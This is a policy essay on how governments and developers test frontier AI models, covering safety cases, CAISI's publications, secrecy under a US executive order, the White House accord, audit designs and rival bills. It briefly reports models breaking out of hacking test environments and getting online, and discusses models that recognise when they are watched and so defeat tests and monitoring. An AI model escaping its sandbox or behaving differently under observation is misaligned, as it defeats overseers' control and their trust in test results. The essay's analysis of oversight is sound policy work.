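The Mythos findings also gave defenders an early warning. A warning system can miss some dangers and still be useful, provided that nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof of safety. Using tests to decide release does treat it as proof, because a model that shows no dangerous ability is released. Barnett and Thiergart accept a more limited role for tests, which is to mark the latest point at which somebody must act.

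Tests can also form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to set out the hazards, explain how it controls them, and get the regulator to accept the case. An AI developer could argue that its model probably lacks a dangerous ability, that filters would block most attempts to use that ability, and that monitoring would catch the rest. The developer would then not have to rely on a weak test result alone.

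Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview takes roughly this form. It draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and tests of relevant abilities, such as keeping secrets. Evidence from outside the tests can also change the conclusion. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because models had broken out of hacking tests.

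For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checked how the new model affected each of the eight claims in its existing argument. It found that the model's greater abilities weakened some claims but judged that the conclusion still held. Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that a developer could dismiss each small change until the argument was no longer credible. A developer could guard against this by setting a date to rebuild the whole argument from scratch.

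A safety case is also weaker than it looks if its parts can fail together. Suppose tests and monitoring each miss a dangerous tendency 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. But if half of each one's failures come from the same cause, such as a model that recognises when people are watching, both will miss it more than 5% of the time. A regulator reviewing the case would need evidence on which causes of failure the tests and monitoring share, as well as how well each works alone.

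## Which part of government should test models, and should it publish what it finds?

To check a developer's safety case, a government needs people who can run the tests themselves. It can put them in a civilian measurement body, which would normally publish its results, or in a security agency, which would normally classify them.

### A measurement body or a security agency

The argument for a civilian body is that many people could use its results. A hospital choosing between two models can check the sellers' claims, a researcher can try to repeat a test, and a legislator can see whether a bill deals with a real danger. Publication also helps keep the testers honest, because outsiders who can read the report are more likely to notice if a laboratory makes a mistake or an official presses it to soften a finding.

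Attackers can also read published test results. If those results listed the hacking techniques that a particular model can perform, a criminal would know which model to use and what to ask for. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

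Hickok objects to how much is kept secret besides the benchmark. Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA decide which models are covered, requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can receive classified briefings, but they can't use them in a public debate. Many of the people who protect power grids and banks from hackers won't know the threshold, although some may get early access to a model as "trusted partners".

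Both kinds of agency have conflicts of interest. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it may want to keep a new hacking method for itself. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. Hackers stole and leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A commerce department has no such use for a flaw, but its job is to promote the industry whose products it tests.

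A government can combine the two designs. The American testing centre leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and works with defence and intelligence agencies on others, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of an intelligence agency, GCHQ, but regularly publishes warnings. What testers are allowed to publish, and who can block publication, therefore matter more than where the testers work.

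### What the American centre published

The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. NIST lists two tests of unreleased models that the institute ran and published jointly with its British counterpart. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same.

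Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw a bigger change. The old institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety together with universities and civil society groups. The new centre would be industry's main contact in government, study national security threats and protect American companies from "burdensome" foreign rules. Oduro feared that research on well-documented harms such as discrimination would get less attention. The British institute had similarly narrowed its work a few months earlier, when it replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and ruled out work on bias.

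The new mission did include publishing evaluations, at least of foreign competitors' models. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the centre began with several DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed that November. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in spring 2026 the centre found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models.

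CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what a buyer or a researcher can get from such a report. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download it. CAISI ran it on its own servers and tested its capabilities on nine benchmarks, as well as its refusals and its resistance to hijacking. The table compares four of the results, in per cent, with those of two Anthropic models.

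| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs into another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

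Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's private programming test, it did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. It was about 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public programming benchmark and 19 points behind on the private one. The wider gap could mean that GLM-5.2 was trained on the public questions, or that the private test is harder and separates models more. Either way, companies considering GLM-5.2 for writing software learned something from CAISI's test that they could not have learned from Z.ai's announcement.

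The safety results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against it succeeded.

CAISI promotes American technology, so a foreign reader might suspect it of marking Chinese models down. It reported several findings in Z.ai's favour, including that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also gave enough detail for others to repeat the public tests, though readers have to trust it on the private ones.

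### The order to stop

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had pushed for security agencies to have a bigger role in testing. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, CAISI kept testing models for the government. Some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

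White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing could slow releases and hinder innovation, whoever did it. That is a reasonable objection to tests that hold up a launch, but it has little to do with publishing the results. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out a month after the model, so it did not delay the release.

OpenAI supported CAISI in a policy blueprint, calling for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a tester it had worked with since 2024. Analysts thought developers might worry that national security officials would judge their models risky and slow their launches.

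The halt was only partial. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on another Chinese model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the first report and 24% in the second. The testers may have changed how they ran the benchmark, but outsiders can ask about the difference only because both reports are public.

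Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November, describes the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping. In October the centre issued guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

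But NIST's list of AI news, as it stood on 5 December, includes no assessment of a named model after Kimi K3. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 report, but the centre seems to have kept publishing advice on how to test while saying much less about what its own tests find. Both assessments it published after the June order were mainly about Chinese models, so Americans have learned more from their government about those than about the models most of them use.

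### A framework nobody can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework required by the order, but would not release it. The framework is supposed to include the rules on confidentiality, security and use that apply when the government gets access to an unreleased model. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

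Several large AI companies and some smaller ones reviewed the framework in Washington the next day. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Fortune (2026), much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

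Security is a reason to hide the threshold, because a hostile developer could use it to judge what American testers consider dangerous. It is harder to think of a security reason to hide how a company applies or how the government must protect a model it borrows. The secrecy also favours the largest developers, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, while a small company that was not invited to comment cannot tell whether its next model would be covered.

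Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress. The claim about releases goes further than the order, which rules out licensing, but what the government later disclosed gives more support to the claim about customer access.

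In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known site that follows AI disputes, lists what the government withheld:

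- a seven-page document dated 31 July with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, with discussion of the government's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the partners that could have early access to a model

The government is withholding the framework partly on national security grounds. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or classified only part of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the point.

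The list of withheld records includes messages to companies dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing customers for early access five weeks before the date on the framework. Outsiders don't know which rules, if any, the officials followed.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI changed directors repeatedly during the same months. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported in August that a Commerce Department official would fill in. By November the centre, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent director.

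In October, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

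Critics of the move fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. It needs the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer estimates a smaller gap, but even on that estimate the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

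The dispute over Fable 5 gives the hopeful reading some support. CAISI's tests appear to have had little influence on the decision to impose export controls, and testers who work near the president's advisers might at least be heard. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But if officials did soften a result about an American model, outsiders would have little chance of finding out, because they have no original to compare it with. Critics would worry much less about moving the testers if the centre still published its results.

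### What Britain and the EU disclose

UK AISI is no more independent in law than the American centre. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and ministers could tell it to stop publishing. It says that it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot game them, and that it publishes selected results without commercial secrets or sensitive security material.

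In practice the institute has become more open about individual models. In May 2024 it published its first results, on five models it did not name. By April 2026 it was naming Claude Mythos Preview, reporting how often the model succeeded, and describing the simulated network the model attacked. But because the institute chooses what to publish, readers cannot tell how many worrying results it has withheld.

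Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, including its AI Office, to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests when it handles developers' information. The Commission must publish a list of the models that carry systemic risk, but it has no general duty to publish its own test results. Under the Code of Practice, developers publish summaries of their safety reports only where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

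A citizen can ask the Commission for a document under the EU's access law. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An assessment of a model that millions of Europeans use might meet that test, but a developer would probably challenge the release in court. So although the EU office can obtain much more from developers than the British institute can, it may find it harder to disclose what it learns.

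### Publishing without helping attackers

A government can withhold the dangerous part of an assessment and publish the rest. The public would benefit from knowing the method, the level of risk, the testers' confidence, and whether the developer acted on the findings.

The report on Kimi K3 covers most of this. The testers explain that they gave the model ten attempts at the same simulated company network as Claude Mythos Preview. They describe the risk in terms a company's board could understand, saying that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. They also acknowledge that their findings are uncertain, because the network had no active defenders, the model completed the attack only once, and its overall cyber score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. An attacker would learn little from these details, and defenders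 got the warning four days before the date by which the model's developer planned to let anyone download it.

Testers can describe a benchmark without releasing its questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, which developed the set with the centre, kept the questions private but reported that about 30 models averaged roughly 50% accuracy and usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

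Whether the developer fixed the flaws is the most awkward item to publish. If a report says that the company fixed only one of two serious flaws, attackers learn that a flaw is still there, and the company may be less willing to take part next time. Reporting that it fixed both gives attackers nothing useful. In software security, researchers conventionally report a flaw to the maker privately and publish it once it is fixed or a deadline has passed, often 90 days. A government tester could do the same, with a longer deadline for flaws that take longer to fix.

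Sometimes it is too dangerous to publish even the level of risk, as in Shevlane and colleagues' example of a new kind of weapon. The government can then tell people what to do without revealing everything it knows. The NSA did this in December when it urged operators of sensitive networks to change their encryption faster, while the details of the newly found weaknesses stayed secret.

Officials could stretch such an exception to cover results that are merely embarrassing. In their October guidance, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA ask developers to tell the public about incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The government's own testers are under no similar commitment. A timetable would help, because people notice when a scheduled report doesn't appear. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces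 the dates of its employment reports in advance. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed its head after weak figures, and the next report, also weak, still came out on schedule.

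## Can one evaluation serve several purposes?

A frontier developer may have to test the same model for its customers, a regulator and a government laboratory, often relying on the same few experts. In 2026 the White House, a group of researchers, members of Congress and Anthropic each proposed using one evaluation for at least two of these purposes. The proposals differ in who tests, who pays, who sees the findings and what happens if they are bad.

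### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of frontier developers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways
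- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether somebody fixes any faults
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports

The company hires the auditor, and the auditor's findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to share those findings with the government or the public.

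Assessing controls is different from testing a model. To assess a filter meant to block requests for help with hacking, an auditor would check that it is on, send it sample requests, and find out whether its alerts reach someone who acts on them. The filter could pass every check without the auditor learning what the model could do for an attacker who got around it. Testing the model without the filter would show that, but not whether the filter was running when customers used the model.

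The break-ins of summer 2026 show why controls need to be checked separately. An inspection of the test environment might have revealed the configuration errors that let Anthropic's and Meta's models get online, but a score for hacking skill would not have.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

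The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. Because each company sets its own standards, two companies could pass with very different ones. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

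Even the auditor's task is a little unclear. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", which could include testing the model itself.

The accord sets no penalty for a bad audit or for failing to hire an auditor. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Someone harmed by a model might therefore cite a missing audit in a lawsuit.

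Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested a stronger version of the accord. In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. For now, the accord mainly helps directors check whether their own company's controls work.

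### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose much deeper audits, in which auditors would verify a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The same audit could inform customers, insurers and regulators. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

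They want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. The public version of a model may be well guarded while staff use an internal version with far more permissions. A company may relax a filter after the audit. Or it may protect its product well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

Their four "AI Assurance Levels" tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

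| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a system, and some internal documents | Possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, safety records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, given some investment |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Not yet |
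| 4, very high | Continuous | All systems, computing hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At both levels, the auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. The word "audited" means little unless the reader knows the level, and the White House accord doesn't specify one. An auditor hired in December could spend a few weeks on one product and still satisfy the accord.

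An audit of this kind is also meant to improve the company. Auditors would work with the developer, which could fix problems before the results were published. This helps quality assurance, but the published report may then describe the company as it was after those fixes. A government that wants to know what the model could do before them, or how long a flaw went unnoticed, also needs the original findings.

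### How much outsiders can see

Outside evaluators often get too little access to serve any of these purposes well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper treats access to the model, information about it and time separately, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

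With black-box access, an evaluator can only prompt the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect all of the model's internals and train it further. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access may suit a model whose release depends on the result. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and extra time and context help them avoid reporting one the model doesn't have.

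The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to phrases in the Code, but this is their interpretation, and a developer could defend a narrower one.

Developers have some good reasons for caution. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size, which is a trade secret. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

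Other industries manage similar risks with accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. A developer can also let evaluators analyse a model through an interface without giving them its weights. Charnock and colleagues expect such measures to work, though some newer privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

### When the developer pays

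The accord and the leading bills all allow a company to pay its own examiner, which gives the examiner a reason to be lenient. Good evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that required polluting factories to hire and pay private environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with 473 factories there and published it in 2013. For about half the factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings.

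These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also easier than rechecking a judgement about catastrophic risk. Still, the result suggests that who appoints and pays the auditor can matter a lot.

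Developers could exploit this even if every auditor were honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a developer with weak controls. If that developer quietly commissions five independent audits and publishes the best, it has about a 41% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Banning fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, but requiring every report to go to the government would make it much harder.

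Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They propose a body that can discipline auditors, based on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies' accounts.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill pending in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require outside examination. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

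The bill would create two separate examinations for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. California's SB 53 has no such check.

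"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, this is a loose standard. If a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion. The model could pass even if a cheap filter would halve the risk. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, which tests for dangerous abilities don't measure.

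The developer would choose and pay both examiners. It could not tie the annual auditor's fee to the result, and the developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. Commerce would set the verifiers' conflict-of-interest rules. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Losing the licence would be the main risk for a verifier, because the bill shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

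Supporters like that the bill doesn't write a particular test into law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also praises this flexibility. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews too, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

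Others doubt that a private market can handle verification. The newsletter writer amuseonx warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that if only a few firms qualify as verifiers, waiting for one could hold back a new developer as effectively as a ban. The spending thresholds exempt small companies, though, and the bill requires the government to study the market every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks outside audits alone are not enough.

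The consequences of a bad report depend on how urgent the danger is. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days with a provisional order, or for 90 days at a time with a final one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order.

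For less urgent problems, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do. It can be fined for not answering, but the bill itself sets no fine for not making a recommended repair, though Commerce might be able to require some repairs by regulation. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, again provided that the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

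Unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, these evaluators would need no licence. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The draft would also override some state laws on testing and reporting.

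Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects criticism of the draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, objects that officials seeking to suspend a model would have to explain why nothing less would work, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Because the draft also appears to stop states from suspending models, he thinks it would leave people less protected than they are now.

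Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information. He added that even someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse strong ones. June's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave Anthropic a reason to worry about such abuse.

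Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes an 18 October reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as the model's release. He promised to narrow the section on state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds, and propose requirements for evaluators and ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

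Mowshowitz was not persuaded by Cimino's comparison of the court process to urgent action on workplace dangers. He replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should block the model first and argue later. He also noted that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the draft's threshold.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the opposite complaint. He said the lower threshold for frontier AI in Anthropic's draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The text may change a good deal, since Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early draft and one of several competing proposals. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would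 let Washington block?* mentions another, by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

Both bills make the government justify a suspension, but at different times. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's order takes effect at once, and the developer can then demand a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until the government convinces a judge, probably using evidence from an evaluator the developer chose. When test results are uncertain, as they usually are for extreme risks, this difference could determine whether a dangerous model is suspended in time and whether a company loses weeks of sales over a false alarm.

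### Different versions for different readers

One evaluation can serve several readers if each gets a different version of the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer and the verifier keep the complete record for at least five years. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. Officials can ask for the supporting material. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report with sensitive passages removed.

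Because Commerce gets the report when the developer does, the developer cannot hide it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and executives, but to regulators only in some cases. Staff may speak more freely to an auditor under that arrangement, but the government could miss something it needs to know. If reports do go directly to Commerce, a safe harbour for problems that a company reports and fixes would make staff less afraid to speak openly.

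The public version is the weakest part of the scheme, because the developer decides what to remove. The developer has to describe and justify each cut. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask Commerce to review a cut, but members of the public can't. The public also couldn't get the government's copy through the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts these reports. The bill is less clear about the annual compliance audit, since one clause gives officials only the edited report and another seems to give them the full one.

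Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. This fixed format would make it harder to publish an uninformative summary. Readers could also distinguish an audit that found no problems from one where the auditor saw very little.

### What one test can cover

A developer that records every attempt, as in the example of the 50 hacking tasks, can calculate several measures from the same runs. An auditor can check the record and rerun a sample of the attempts, which takes much less work than rerunning them all.

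But the product team and the security agency still need separate sets of runs, one with safeguards on and the other with them off. An auditor of controls needs to check things that neither set covers, such as whether anyone reads the alerts.

| | Quality assurance | Compliance | Information for government | Shared or separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Developer or deployer | Developer, with a check by an outside auditor or regulator | Government testers, or outsiders with deep access | Partly shared: one outside team can serve regulator and government if it is independent and has enough access |
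| Subject of the test | The finished product in its normal setting | Whatever the rule covers: the model, its safeguards or the company's controls | The model with safeguards off, and the safeguards themselves | Separate tests, except where the rule covers the same version of the model |
| Measure | How reliably the product does its job | The measure fixed in advance | The most a capable attacker could achieve | Shared if the version and instructions are the same and the developer records every attempt |
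| Audience | Product team and customers | Regulator, with a summary for the public | Officials and the people who defend likely targets | One record, but separate reports |
| Consequence of a bad result | Repair the product, delay it or don't buy it | Correction, a fine or suspension | Warnings, patches and stronger defences | Separate decisions |
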